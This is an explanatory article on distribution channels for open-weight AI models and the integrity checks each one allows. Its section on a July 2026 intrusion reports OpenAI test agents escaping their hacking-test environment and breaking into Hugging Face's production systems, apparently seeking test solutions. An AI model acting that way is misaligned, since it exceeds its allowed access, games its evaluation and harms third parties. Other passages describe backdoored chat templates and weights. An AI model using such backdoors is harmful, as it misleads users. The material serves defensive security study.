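# How AI Model Files Are Distributed and What Each Channel Lets You Verify

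## What a model download contains and what can be verified

An open-weight AI model is a trained model whose developer publishes the files so that anyone can download and run it on their own hardware. Most people get such models from a model hub, a website that hosts models from many publishers. The largest, Hugging Face, held around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). The same files also reach users through copies on other servers, container registries, plain web links, torrents and software package managers. Each of these routes from publisher to user is a distribution channel.

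The files often pass through several parties, and nobody can tell by looking at 17 gigabytes of numbers whether someone has changed a few of them. Users have to rely on cryptographic checks or on trust. How useful a check is depends on which files it covers and where the user got the value to check against.

### The files of one model

For example, the Hugging Face listing for IBM's *granite-4.1-8b*, a language model of ordinary size, contains 16 files totaling 17.6 GB.

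| Files | Size | Contents | What happens in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four `.safetensors` files | 17.58 GB | The weights, the numbers that training produced | Software reads the numbers; nothing in the files runs |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | 29.9 kB | A list of which weights are in which file | Read as data |
| `config.json`, `generation_config.json` | 950 bytes | The model's architecture and default settings | Read as data, though the settings affect the output |
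| `tokenizer.json` and four related files | 9.7 MB | Rules for turning text into numbered tokens and back | Read as data, though the rules affect the output |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 6.1 kB | A short program that formats conversations | Runs each time a program formats a chat |
| `model.sig` | 11.1 kB | A signature | Nothing, unless the user runs a verification tool |
| `README.md`, `.gitattributes` | 34 kB | Documentation and repository settings | Not needed to run the model |

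The model artifact is the set of files a user needs to run the model. All but about 10 MB of the download is weights, which are the most inert part of it. A safetensors file consists of a header, which gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. GGUF, which is common on personal computers, is also a data format, but it packs the weights, settings and chat template into a single file.

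Many older models come as pickle files, which can contain commands as well as data. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter follows to rebuild the object. Most of the instructions are harmless, but some import a function from a Python module on the user's machine, and others call it with arguments taken from the file. Whoever wrote the file can therefore run commands on the computer that loads it. *Pickle Scanning*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation, demonstrates this by adding a command to a pickle that holds one line of text. When Python loads the file, it prints the added message and then returns the original text intact. Someone who loaded a model altered in this way could get a working model and have no reason to be suspicious.

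Pickle is becoming less common in new releases. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (2025) had put the share among popular models at 44.9%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because *PickleBall* did not limit its sample to new repositories, and publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it.

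Some repositories also contain ordinary Python code. A developer who invents a new architecture has to supply the code that applies the weights, because the standard libraries don't have it yet. Hugging Face's transformers library runs such code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option, and the code then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74% of the total, and in 4.65% of repositories on the Chinese hub ModelScope. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models, includes custom code, while Granite has no Python files.

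The download also includes a chat template, which is easier to overlook. A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, with no built-in division into messages. The template, a program written in the templating language Jinja2, turns the messages of a conversation into that sequence and marks who wrote each one. IBM's *prompt engineering* guide recommends libraries that apply the official template automatically, so most users never see it. A template normally produces only text, although a flaw in the llama-cpp-python library once allowed templates to run arbitrary code as well. The text alone can change how a model behaves. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested altered templates on eighteen models without changing the weights. When a prompt contained a chosen trigger phrase, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. The paper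 measured no loss on other prompts.

A user who had checked only the weights of those models would have found nothing wrong. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) concludes that signing only the weights likewise leaves templates and configuration open to change, while signing the entire release and verifying it at the time of use prevents the paper's attack by construction.

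### Digests

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length value, called a digest, from a file of any length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit digest, normally written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes give the same digest on every computer, and any change to them gives an unrelated digest. For example, the SHA-256 digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ in a single bit. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest as an existing one.

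A user who knows what digest a file ought to have, its reference digest, can therefore compute the digest of the file that arrived and compare the two:

$$H(\text{received file}) = \text{reference digest}$$

If the digests match, the user has the same bytes that someone used to compute the reference digest. If the publisher computed it, the check establishes integrity, meaning that the user received the bytes the publisher released. The weak point is the source of the reference digest, since the hash comparison itself is very reliable.

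A digest can reveal that an intruder has replaced a file only if the user gets the digest from somewhere the intruder doesn't control. Suppose a server offers a file containing only the word "hello", and a web page on the same server gives the file's digest, which begins 2cf24dba. If a fault during the download changes the file to "Hello", the user computes a digest beginning 185f8db3, sees that it doesn't match, and downloads the file again. But if an intruder who controls the server replaces the file with "Hello" and changes the digest on the page to match, the user's check passes.

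This happened to Linux Mint, an operating system, on February 20, 2016. Attackers broke into the project's website and pointed its download links to a version with a backdoor, and hundreds of people downloaded it, according to *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of such attacks. A reader's comment under gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised*, which cites a ZDNet report, adds that the digests on the site had also changed to match the altered files. Micah Lee pointed out at the time, in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, that anyone who can change a download link on a website can also change the checksum next to it, whichever hash function the site uses.

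Lee also objected that the site did not use HTTPS, which protects web connections with an encryption protocol called TLS. TLS lets the user's software confirm that it has reached the server named in the web address, and it prevents anyone on the network in between from altering the file or the digest unnoticed. HTTPS would have protected Linux Mint's users from such tampering, but it would not have stopped the attack that occurred, because TLS does not control what the server sends. TLS also protects the file only during the download. The saved file contains no record of the TLS connection, so a colleague who receives a copy cannot use TLS to check it.

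### Signatures and trust roots

A digital signature addresses the dishonest server. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. From the private key and the digest of a file, the publisher computes a signature. Anyone can then run the check

$$\text{Verify}(\text{public key},\ \text{digest},\ \text{signature}) = \text{true or false}$$

where the digest is the one the user has just computed from the received file. The result is true only if someone with the private key signed that exact digest. An intruder who controls the server can replace the file and the posted digest, but can't sign the replacement without the private key.

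Linux Mint's developers still had sole control of their keys, according to CNCF, so a signature check would have exposed the altered version. The project signed a list of digests and put it on its download mirrors, but Lee found no mention of the signed list on the download page.

To check a signature, users need the publisher's real public key. If they get the key from the same server as the file, an intruder on that server can replace both. Every check depends on something the user already trusts, whether a key, a website or an organization, and this is called the trust root. With signatures, users can get the key once, preferably from a different source, and use it to check everything the publisher releases afterwards. However, anyone who steals the private key can sign any file as the publisher.

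A model has many files, and signing each one separately would allow files from different releases to be mixed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a signed manifest instead. The publisher lists the digest of every file and signs the list. The user verifies the signature, recomputes the digests of the files on disk, and accepts the model only if they all match the list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for storing such a signature in one small file beside the model.

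### Attestations and transparency logs

A plain signature on a file shows that the holder of a certain key signed it, but not what the signer meant. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for software supply-chain security, notes that the signature could mean "we made this" or "we consider this fit for use", and that the signer and user have to agree on the meaning separately. An attestation is a signed statement that identifies an artifact by its digest and makes an explicit claim about it, such as which build system produced it and from which inputs.

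CoSAI sorts the claims that matter for models into three groups. Integrity claims tie a model to a digest. Provenance claims describe who made the model, how and from what. Property claims cover everything else, such as a score on a particular test. The signature identifies the person or organization making the claim. It remains valid even if the claim is false, in which case the user's remedy is to stop trusting that signer.

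Key theft is harder to deal with, because the thief's signatures look just like the owner's. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, addresses this by avoiding long-lived keys. Roughly, the signer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that ties a new key to that account for a few minutes, signs, and discards the key. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a transparency log, which the user's software checks during verification. Users must then trust the account provider and Sigstore's operators, rather than a key that the publisher guards.

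A transparency log is a public record to which entries can only be added. Its entries are arranged in a tree of digests, and the top digest depends on every entry. If the operator altered or removed an old entry, the log would no longer match the top digest that others had saved. Proving that an entry is in the log takes about log₂ *n* digests for *n* entries, or about 30 for a billion entries.

A public log of signatures can expose "split-view" attacks, in which one user secretly receives a different model from everyone else, but it doesn't prevent them. A thief with a stolen account can still sign a malicious model and send it to a single victim. The victim's check passes only if the signature appears in the log, where the account's owner can discover it, provided someone is checking. Google therefore slightly overstated the protection when it announced a model-signing tool in April 2025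 and wrote that the log rules out these attacks.

### What to ask of every channel

With these tools in hand, one can put the same four questions to any distribution channel:

1. Are these the bytes that the publisher released?
2. Is the publisher who the user thinks it is?
3. Is this the version the user wants, and if that means the newest one, is it really the newest?
4. Can someone who receives a copy later repeat the checks?

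Digests and signatures deal with the first two questions, given a sound trust root. Versions need separate treatment because a model's name is usually a mutable reference, meaning that its content can change. The listing for Qwen's Qwen3-8B shows that the team replaced one of the tokenizer files about a month after the first upload and added a license file some months later. Two people who downloaded "Qwen3-8B" half a year apart can therefore have different but authentic files. Users can avoid this by pinning, which means requesting the files by an identifier bound to fixed content, such as a digest. Pinning ensures that the user gets the same version every time, but neither pinning nor a signature ensures that it is the latest. Old signatures normally remain valid, so a server can present an old signed release as the current one (a rollback attack).

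A separate signature file can be copied along with a model. Hugging Face hosts a Granite model with a `model.sig` among files that someone uploaded as a folder. The file proves nothing until someone runs the verification with IBM's key or identity, and anyone who alters a copy can delete it. Few users would notice, because many legitimate models, including Qwen3-8B, have no signature file. Signing therefore protects only users who know the model should have a signature and refuse it without one, although CoSAI says that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model.

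### Authentic and safe

A fifth question is whether the model is safe to run, which no digest or signature can show. A publisher can train a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, and then sign it. The file will pass every check because it is exactly what the publisher released. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who compresses another developer's model into a smaller version can also add a backdoor and validly sign the result. The safetensors format keeps executable code out of the weights file, but, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes, it does not prevent malicious behavior in the model itself.

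Checking whether a model is safe requires examining the model itself, and the tools for that are still weak. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. It labeled four of the five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it cleared none of the models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) had more success on a narrower problem. Its method can often recover part of the trigger phrase from the weights of a fine-tuned model (an existing model that someone has trained further). It picks the right token out of a vocabulary of 49,152 without running the suspect model. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it during training without weakening the backdoor.

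Authenticity is still indirectly useful for safety. The trigger-finding method needs a copy of the base model that the auditor already trusts, and the auditor can get one by checking digests and signatures. If a competent tester has examined a model and published its digests, anyone whose files match those digests knows that the test results apply to their copy.

### The channels and the parties they add

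A user who received the files from the publisher in person would have to trust only the publisher, but every distribution channel adds other parties to trust. A trust boundary is any point where the model passes to a party whose honesty and security the user must rely on.

| Channel | Parties between publisher and user |
| --- | --- |
| Model hub | The hub's operator, its storage and delivery services, and anyone who can get into the publisher's account |
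| Mirror or cache | The operator of the copy, in addition to the original source |
| Converted or compressed copy | The person who made the conversion, often a volunteer, and the hub that hosts the result |
| Container registry (a server for packaged software that can also hold models), including Ollama's | The registry's operator and whoever packaged the model for it |
| Direct download | The website's operator and hosting company |
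| Torrent | The strangers who supply the pieces, and whoever posted the torrent or link |
| Software package manager | The package's maintainer, the package index, and any other server from which the package fetches weights |

These parties can fail in different ways. If a mirror, registry or cache alters a file, a digest from the original publisher will expose the change. If an attacker takes over the publisher's hub account, the hub will display correct digests for the attacker's files, so the user needs a signature whose trust root lies outside that account. If someone uploads an altered model under their own name as an improved version, there is no forgery to detect, because the files are intact and the uploader did publish them. Siddiq and colleagues include all three cases in their analysis of how malicious code could reach users.

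Models also move between channels. A model may go from a hub to a volunteer who compresses it, and then to a registry. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* finds no standard integrity check that works across platforms. Even when publishers sign their models, the signatures often aren't checked. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalog, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, reports that verification during download is still a manual step.

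## How a model hub names, stores and delivers files

Every model on the Hugging Face Hub is stored in a Git repository. Git, the version-control system most programmers use to track changes to their code, computes a cryptographic hash of everything it stores. A user can follow these hashes from the name of a version to the SHA-256 digest of each weight file. The official download tool normally skips the last step, which is to compare that digest with the file on the user's disk.

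The first of the four weight files in IBM's Granite model can serve as an example.

### From a name to a commit

A request for the file specifies the repository, the file name and the revision (the version). The repository is `ibm-granite/granite-4.1-8b`, which combines the publisher's account name with the model's name, and the file is `model-00001-of-00004.safetensors`. Most users leave out the revision, so the download tool uses `main`, the default branch.

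A commit is a snapshot of every file in the repository, plus an author's name, a date, a message and the previous commit's identifier. A branch, such as `main`, is a movable label on a commit. When IBM uploads a change, Git creates a new commit and moves `main` to it, leaving the old commit unchanged. A commit's identifier is a 40-character hexadecimal digest of its contents. A user who requests the file by commit identifier instead of `main` has pinned the file to that commit.

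These identifiers use SHA-1, a hash function that is older and weaker than SHA-256. In 2017 researchers constructed two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. But that attack requires one person to prepare both files together, and Git has since added code that recognizes files made this way. An intruder on the hub would have to create a commit that matches one somebody else has already made, which is harder, and nobody has publicly shown how to do it.

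### The pointer file

Git copes badly with files of several gigabytes. Anyone who clones a repository receives its entire history, and for model weights, as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* points out, that can mean gigabytes of old versions that the user never needs. The Hub therefore keeps the weights in separate storage. The repository itself has only a small text file in their place, called a pointer, in a format that comes from a Git extension named Git LFS (Large File Storage). Apart from a line giving the version of the format, the pointer contains this:

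```
oid sha256:<64 hexadecimal characters>
size <number of bytes>
```

The first line is the digest of the real file and the second is its length. The publisher supplies the digest. Hugging Face's *xet documentation* tells anyone uploading a large file to the Hub to commit a pointer containing the file's SHA-256, and the official upload tool does this automatically.

Through the pointer, the commit identifier also covers the weights:

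$$\text{commit identifier} \rightarrow \text{list of files} \rightarrow \text{pointer} \rightarrow \text{SHA-256 of the weights}$$

A commit identifier leads to a list of files, then to a pointer, and then to the weights, and each step follows a digest. If someone changes a single weight, the SHA-256 of the weights file changes, so a correct pointer has to change too, along with the list of files and the commit identifier. A pinned commit therefore fixes what the digest of the weights should be.

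Pinning a download to a commit doesn't guarantee that the server sends the right weights. The server sends the weights separately from the commit, so a faulty or malicious server could send a different file even when the commit, the file list and the pointer are all correct. The user can detect this only by computing the SHA-256 of the received file and comparing it with the one in the pointer.

The official Python library, `huggingface_hub`, which most programs use to download models, leaves a second gap because it doesn't fetch the commit or the pointer. Instead, it requests a short description of the file from the Hub. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* defines the fields as the commit identifier, the size, the download address, some data for the storage system and a value called the etag. For a large file, the etag is the SHA-256 from the pointer. The library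 therefore receives a reference digest, but it can't verify from this description that the digest belongs to the commit.

Standard tools can close both gaps. A user can clone the repository with Git, setting `GIT_LFS_SKIP_SMUDGE=1` to skip the large files, then check out the pinned commit and compare the digest in the pointer with the output of `sha256sum` on the weights. Git hashes the data it receives, so the Hub can't substitute a different pointer under the same commit identifier. The clone takes seconds because the pointers are tiny.

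### Storage in chunks

Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* says the company bought the startup XetHub in August 2024 to replace Git LFS as the storage behind the pointers. The new system, Xet, became the default for new users in May 2025 and held 500,000 repositories with 20 petabytes of data by July, according to Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025).

The old system stored a complete new copy whenever a file changed. Xet cuts each file into chunks of about 64 KB and stores identical chunks only once. It chooses where to cut based on the content rather than at fixed distances. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) gives the example of inserting "42" after the H in the alphabet. The insertion moves every later letter two places, so with cuts at fixed positions, all the later chunks would look new. Cuts based on the content move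 with the letters, so only the chunk around the insertion changes.

Hugging Face counts 312,500 chunks in a 20 GB file, so a Granite weight file of average size, 4.4 GB, has about 69,000. Xet packs the chunks into larger blocks called xorbs. For each file, it keeps an ordered list that gives a xorb and a range of chunks within it for each stretch of the file. The IETF's *XET* (2026), a draft specification, calls this list a file reconstruction. Xet also shares chunks between repositories, so part of the Granite file could be data that a stranger first uploaded in another model. Xet treats two chunks as the same only if their hashes match, so this sharing is harmless as long as no two different chunks have the same hash.

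How a file is delivered depends on whether the user's software supports Xet. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* describes how software with Xet support first requests the reconstruction list, then fetches the data and assembles the file itself. The Python library has installed the component needed for this by default since version 0.32.0. Older versions, web browsers and simple download commands such as `curl` use what Hugging Face calls a bridge, which rebuilds the file on the server and returns a single URL.

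Two people who run the same command can therefore get the file in different ways. Both should end up with the same file and the same SHA-256, because Hugging Face kept the pointer format when it changed the storage.

### What the download tool checks

When the Python library downloads a file over plain HTTP, it checks the file's size. In *OSError*, a user named superbigtree posted a typical failure. The tool had only 1,295,450,257 of the 4,781,917,964 bytes expected for one file of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and it stopped with the message "Consistency check failed". The disk was full. *Solving Interrupted Downloads of Large Models on Hugging Face*, a forum thread about DeepSeek-V3, contains the same error and a trace showing that the function for plain HTTP downloads raised it.

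Despite its name, the "consistency check" only compares file lengths. It works well for catching interrupted downloads, by far the most common fault, but it doesn't protect against tampering. Granite stores each weight in two bytes whatever its value, so an attacker can change any number of weights without changing the size of the file.

Xet allows a better check because it identifies chunks, xorbs and whole files by their hashes. A client can compute the Xet hash of the assembled file and compare it with the one it requested, which would catch a damaged or substituted chunk. However, the Xet hash differs from the SHA-256 in the pointer, and the two stages in Hugging Face's overview of the protocol do not include a comparison with the pointer. A user also cannot tell from a finished download which hashes the client computed. It is safest to assume only that a default download has the right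 length.

The Python library does compute the SHA-256 in one situation, when the user downloads into an ordinary folder that already contains the file and the library has no record of how it got there. The library then compares the result with the etag to avoid downloading the file again. It therefore already has the code and the reference digest it would need to check every download. Speed is the most likely reason it doesn't, though hashing a model of this size doesn't take long. At one gigabyte per second, all of Granite takes 18 seconds, and a 700 GB model would take about 12 minutes.

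### The local cache and `hf cache verify`

Unless the user chooses a folder, the downloaded file goes into a cache on the user's disk. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* documents the layout so that other programs can share it, and the list of those that do includes llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Each repository has a directory with three parts:

| Directory | Contents |
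| --- | --- |
| `blobs` | The files themselves, each named after its etag |
| `refs` | For each branch, the commit it pointed to at the last download |
| `snapshots` | One folder per commit, with the normal file names linking to the blobs |

The library thus stores the Granite weight file under the SHA-256 digest that the Hub reported. It copies this digest from the etag without computing it, so the name alone doesn't prove that the contents match. A user can check this offline by running `sha256sum` on the file and comparing the result with the file's name. However, someone who can write to the cache could alter the file and rename it so that it still passes this check.

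The library doesn't hash cached files again when a program loads them. If the user specifies a full commit identifier and the file is already cached, the library returns it without contacting the Hub. On a shared server, anyone with write access to the cache can alter a model, and the library won't detect the change when a program next loads it.

The command `hf cache verify` checks local files against those on the Hub. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes `hf`, the tool that includes this command and comes with the Python library. Developers discussed the proposed code in October 2025 in response to a user's request for a way to check local files. According to Hugging Face, the command gets the revision's file list from the Hub, matches it with the local copy, and then computes and compares checksums. The checksum is the SHA-256 from the pointer for large files and Git's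 SHA-1 identifier for small ones, such as `config.json`. A third-party library, hfutils, offers a similar comparison.

If a checksum doesn't match, the command prints the details and reports failure to the script that called it. According to Hugging Face's documentation, missing and extra files produce only a warning unless the user adds `--fail-on-missing-files` or `--fail-on-extra-files`. Without the second option, an automated check that looks only for failures would miss a Python file that somebody has added to a model's folder, because the Hub has no checksum to compare it with.

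The command fetches all its reference digests from the Hub when the user runs it. This makes it a good way to detect a failing disk, a bad copy or tampering by a colleague. But an intruder who controls the Hub could replace the digests along with the files, and the checksums on Linux Mint's website have the same weakness. To check the Hub itself, the user needs a digest from another source or from an earlier date.

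### What `main` means for someone who doesn't pin

A user who requests `main` gets whatever commit the Hub currently returns for that branch. The Python library checks the branch again each time a program loads the model, and downloads any files that have changed. The publisher may have only corrected a typo in the documentation, or may have replaced the chat template or the weights. A company that loads a model from `main` whenever its server starts can therefore end up running a different model after a routine restart, without having changed its own code.

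When the library fetches a complete repository, it first looks up the commit that `main` points to and then requests every file from that commit. Someone who downloads files from `main` one at a time may get files from different commits, because `main` can change between downloads.

The risk is greatest for models with custom Python code. A user may have read the code before setting `trust_remote_code`, but that permission also covers later versions. The transformers library prints a warning when it downloads a new version of such a file and suggests pinning a revision. Some repositories contain only weights and refer to code in another repository. Pinning the weights doesn't pin that code, so transformers has a separate setting for it, `code_revision`.

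A repository owner can delete a tag such as `v1.0` and recreate it on a different commit, so a tag, like a branch, can change what it points to. Only the full commit identifier always refers to the same content.

Pinning has drawbacks too. Users who pin a version don't receive corrections, and publishers quite often have to correct a new model's chat template or tokenizer in the first weeks after release. A pinned version can also disappear, since owners can delete a repository or collapse its history into a single commit. The download then fails visibly, and the user needs to have kept a copy.

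Someone who copies a commit identifier from the Hub's website pins the version shown at that time, even if an intruder has already changed the model. A pin is most useful when it records a version that somebody has tested or that the publisher has named outside the Hub.

Users who want the newest version have to trust the Hub to point `main` at it. If the Hub presented an old commit as current, the download tool would accept it. Each commit identifies its predecessor, so a program that saved the last commit it had seen could check whether the new one descends from it, but the tool doesn't do this. If the library can't reach the Hub, it uses the commit that `main` pointed to at the last download, which may be out of date.

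### Signed commits and the "Verified" badge

Git lets people enter any author name in a commit. Anyone can write a commit under IBM's name, but only people with access to IBM's account can upload it to IBM's repository. Authors can show that they made a commit by signing it with a private key, usually using the program GPG. The Hub displays a "Verified" badge beside the commit if the signature matches a public key that the author has added to their Hugging Face account.

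The Hub signs commits made through its website or upload tool with its own key, and it shows the badge on these commits too. Most models are uploaded this way. On such a commit, the badge means that the uploader was logged in to the account or had one of its access tokens, so an attacker with a stolen token would get the same badge. An attacker who had taken over the whole account could also add a new GPG key and sign commits with it.

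The badge is not evidence of the files' quality or safety, and it can appear without anyone reviewing them. It also doesn't establish that the account belongs to the company it is named after, which the Hub checks separately for organizations.

A signature made with the publisher's own key can prove much more if users verify it themselves. The signature covers the commit, which fixes the list of files and their pointers, and the pointers contain the SHA-256 of every weight file in the snapshot. This includes files that other people added in earlier commits, even if the signer only edited the documentation. To verify the signature and the weights, the user has to get the publisher's public key from a source other than the Hub, clone the repository, run `git verify-commit`, and check that the hashes of the weights match the pointers.

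Very few people are likely to go to this trouble. The download tool fetches files rather than commits, so it doesn't save the signature to the user's disk, and a colleague who receives a copy of the files has no signature to verify.

### ModelScope and Kaggle

Alibaba's ModelScope also keeps models in Git repositories, while Google's Kaggle numbers each version of a model.

| | Hugging Face | ModelScope | Kaggle |
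| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How a user names a version | Commit, tag or branch | Commit, tag or branch | Version number |
| Version if the user names none | `main` | `master` | The latest |
| What the official Python tool checks after a plain download | Size | SHA-256 | MD5 |
| Where the reference value comes from | The hub | The hub | Google's storage servers |

ModelScope's tool computes the SHA-256 of the downloaded file by default and reports an error if the value differs from the hub's record. Hugging Face's tool requires a separate command for this check. Kaggle's tool compares an MD5 checksum, which is suitable for detecting accidental damage and little else, because anyone with a laptop can construct two files with the same MD5 digest. Kaggle's version numbers are also weaker than commit identifiers, because a user can't recompute a version number from the files and has to trust Kaggle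 not to put different files under it.

On each of the three hubs, the file and its reference value come from the same company. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the purchase still needs regulatory clearance.

### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which all of these checks depend on. They were apparently looking for the solutions to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to July 9–13, Hugging Face's first announcement to July 16 and OpenAI's admission of its role to July 21. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure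 for about two and a half days of the attack, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach).

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported unauthorized access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that the company's services used. It described the company's own software packages and container images as "verified clean", but for public models, datasets and applications it reported only "no evidence of tampering". The second statement is weaker, since an investigator can fail to find evidence without having checked every file. The announcement didn't explain how the company had examined the models, for instance whether it had hashed the stored weights again and compared the results with the pointers.

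A longer report followed on July 27. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage from it that is firmer. According to that passage, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test. No other public models, datasets, applications or packages "were affected", and the only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches.

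The intrusion extended beyond the five datasets. Dubach, who went through the successive versions of the reports, lists an internal database, service credentials, production clusters and a few source-code repositories among the things the agents reached. They opened one secret object containing 136 keys, although the company's controls blocked 84 other attempts on stores of credentials and keys. They also obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorized commit, container image or package that had shipped through its software supply chain, and no sign that the machines it examined had been used to write to the database.

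Dubach calls these "bounded findings" because the absence of an unauthorized package doesn't mean that the agents lacked write access. That's fair, but the evidence still strongly suggests that the models are intact. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, outside specialists took part in the investigation, and the agents seem to have been looking for test solutions rather than trying to influence other people's models. But nearly everything the public knows about the state of the models comes from the company that was breached.

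Users could have made some checks of their own. Which ones would have worked depends on what an intruder had changed:

| Hypothetical change on the Hub | Size check | `hf cache verify` on a new download | SHA-256 recorded before the intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered weights of the same size, with the old pointer | Passes | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| A new commit on `main`, with altered weights and a matching pointer | Passes | Passes | Mismatch |
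| A false digest for an old commit, with altered weights to match | Passes | Passes | Mismatch |

Users who pinned an earlier commit would not have downloaded the new commit on `main`. A pin would have protected them from a false digest for an old commit only if they got the pointer through Git, because the download tool accepts the digest that the Hub reports.

A digest from before the intrusion covers all three cases, although a mismatch on `main` might only mean that the publisher had released an update. Many users had such digests without realizing it, because if they had downloaded a model before July 11, the name of each weight file in their cache was the SHA-256 that the Hub had reported at the time. They could have downloaded the same commit again into an empty folder, hashed the new files and compared the results with the old names. `sha256sum` would have been a better choice for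 this than Hugging Face's own tool, since users had reason to question the company's software too.

People without an old copy could have compared the files with those on ModelScope, if the publisher had uploaded the same model there, or checked the publisher's signature in the few cases where one existed. Publishers were best placed to check, because they could compare the Hub's files with their originals. On July 16, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, but didn't suggest hashing their models. Reviewing account activity would help a publisher notice an upload made with a stolen token.

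## Publisher identity and malware scanning on hubs

Digest checks don't detect an attacker who uploads a model under someone else's name or a similar-looking one. The Hub lists the correct SHA-256 for the attacker's file, just as it does for IBM's, so the user's copy matches. Users then depend on how reliably account names identify publishers and on whether the hub's malware scanners catch what the attacker put in the files.

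### Accounts, badges and tokens

In a name such as `ibm-granite/granite-4.1-8b`, only the part before the slash identifies the publisher. It is the name of an account, which belongs to one person or to an organization. Anyone can create an organization by filling in a web form, according to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*. No two accounts can have the same name at the same time, but otherwise a name generally goes to whoever registers it first.

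An organization on Hugging Face can add its email domain to its settings so that people with an address at that domain can join. Hugging Face reviews the domain and, if it approves, puts a "verified" badge on the organization's page. Outsiders know little about how the review works. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Organization email domain pending verification*, KhalidF asked why a request was stuck and learned only that such reviews happen regularly. In another thread, *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, an employee of a research company reports that Hugging Face gave the badge to one of the company's two organizations and denied it to the other without notifying anyone.

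The badge is therefore fairly good evidence that someone at the company runs an account, but an account without one may be just as genuine. Following the link to the hub from the publisher's own website is more reliable, because trust then depends on the company's web address, which an impostor on the hub doesn't control.

Programs that upload models usually identify themselves with an access token, a long random string that the account's owner creates on the website. Anyone who has a token with write permission can upload as that account. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* explains that organizations on the Team and Enterprise plans can require two-factor authentication for all their members. The second factor protects the login, but a program with a token doesn't log in, so someone who steals the token doesn't need it.

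Tokens are often stored in configuration files and environment variables, where credential-stealing malware searches. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the July 2026 intruders obtained some of Hugging Face's own service credentials, but there seems to be no public case of someone using a stolen token to replace a well-known publisher's model. Such an attack would be hard to spot because the altered model would appear in the right account, with the company's badge, and `main` would point to it. Only users who had pinned an earlier commit, or who checked a signature made with a key kept elsewhere, would have any protection.

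Hugging Face documents two features that should make token theft less likely. One scans for secrets uploaded by accident. The other, "Trusted Publishers", is for automated build systems. On other platforms, a feature of that name replaces the stored token with a credential that expires within minutes.

### Lookalike names

Most impostors register a new account, which is easier than stealing one. On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the impostor had copied the real model's description almost word for word. The repository was near the top of the trending list and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

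The malicious part was a Python script, `loader.py`, which downloaded a program that steals information from Windows computers. Victims had to run the script themselves after downloading the repository, either directly or through a file called `start.bat`. They presumably did so because they thought this was the normal way to run the model.

Comparing the files with the digests in OpenAI's own repository would have exposed the fake, but a user who knew to look there would have downloaded the model from there. The trending list and the download count did not help either. A download count records requests rather than people, so an attacker can inflate it with a script.

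Software can also confuse names, even when no human misreads one. The transformers function `from_pretrained` loads a model from either a folder on the user's disk or a name on the Hub, and `checkpoints/my-model` could be either. If the folder is missing, the library looks on the Hub for an account called `checkpoints`. Programmers commonly save models in a folder with that name. The security company Checkmarx found the account name still available and registered it, along with several others, to keep them from attackers. Hugging Face then locked Checkmarx out for violating its terms of service, but later restored the account.

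### Deleted and transferred names

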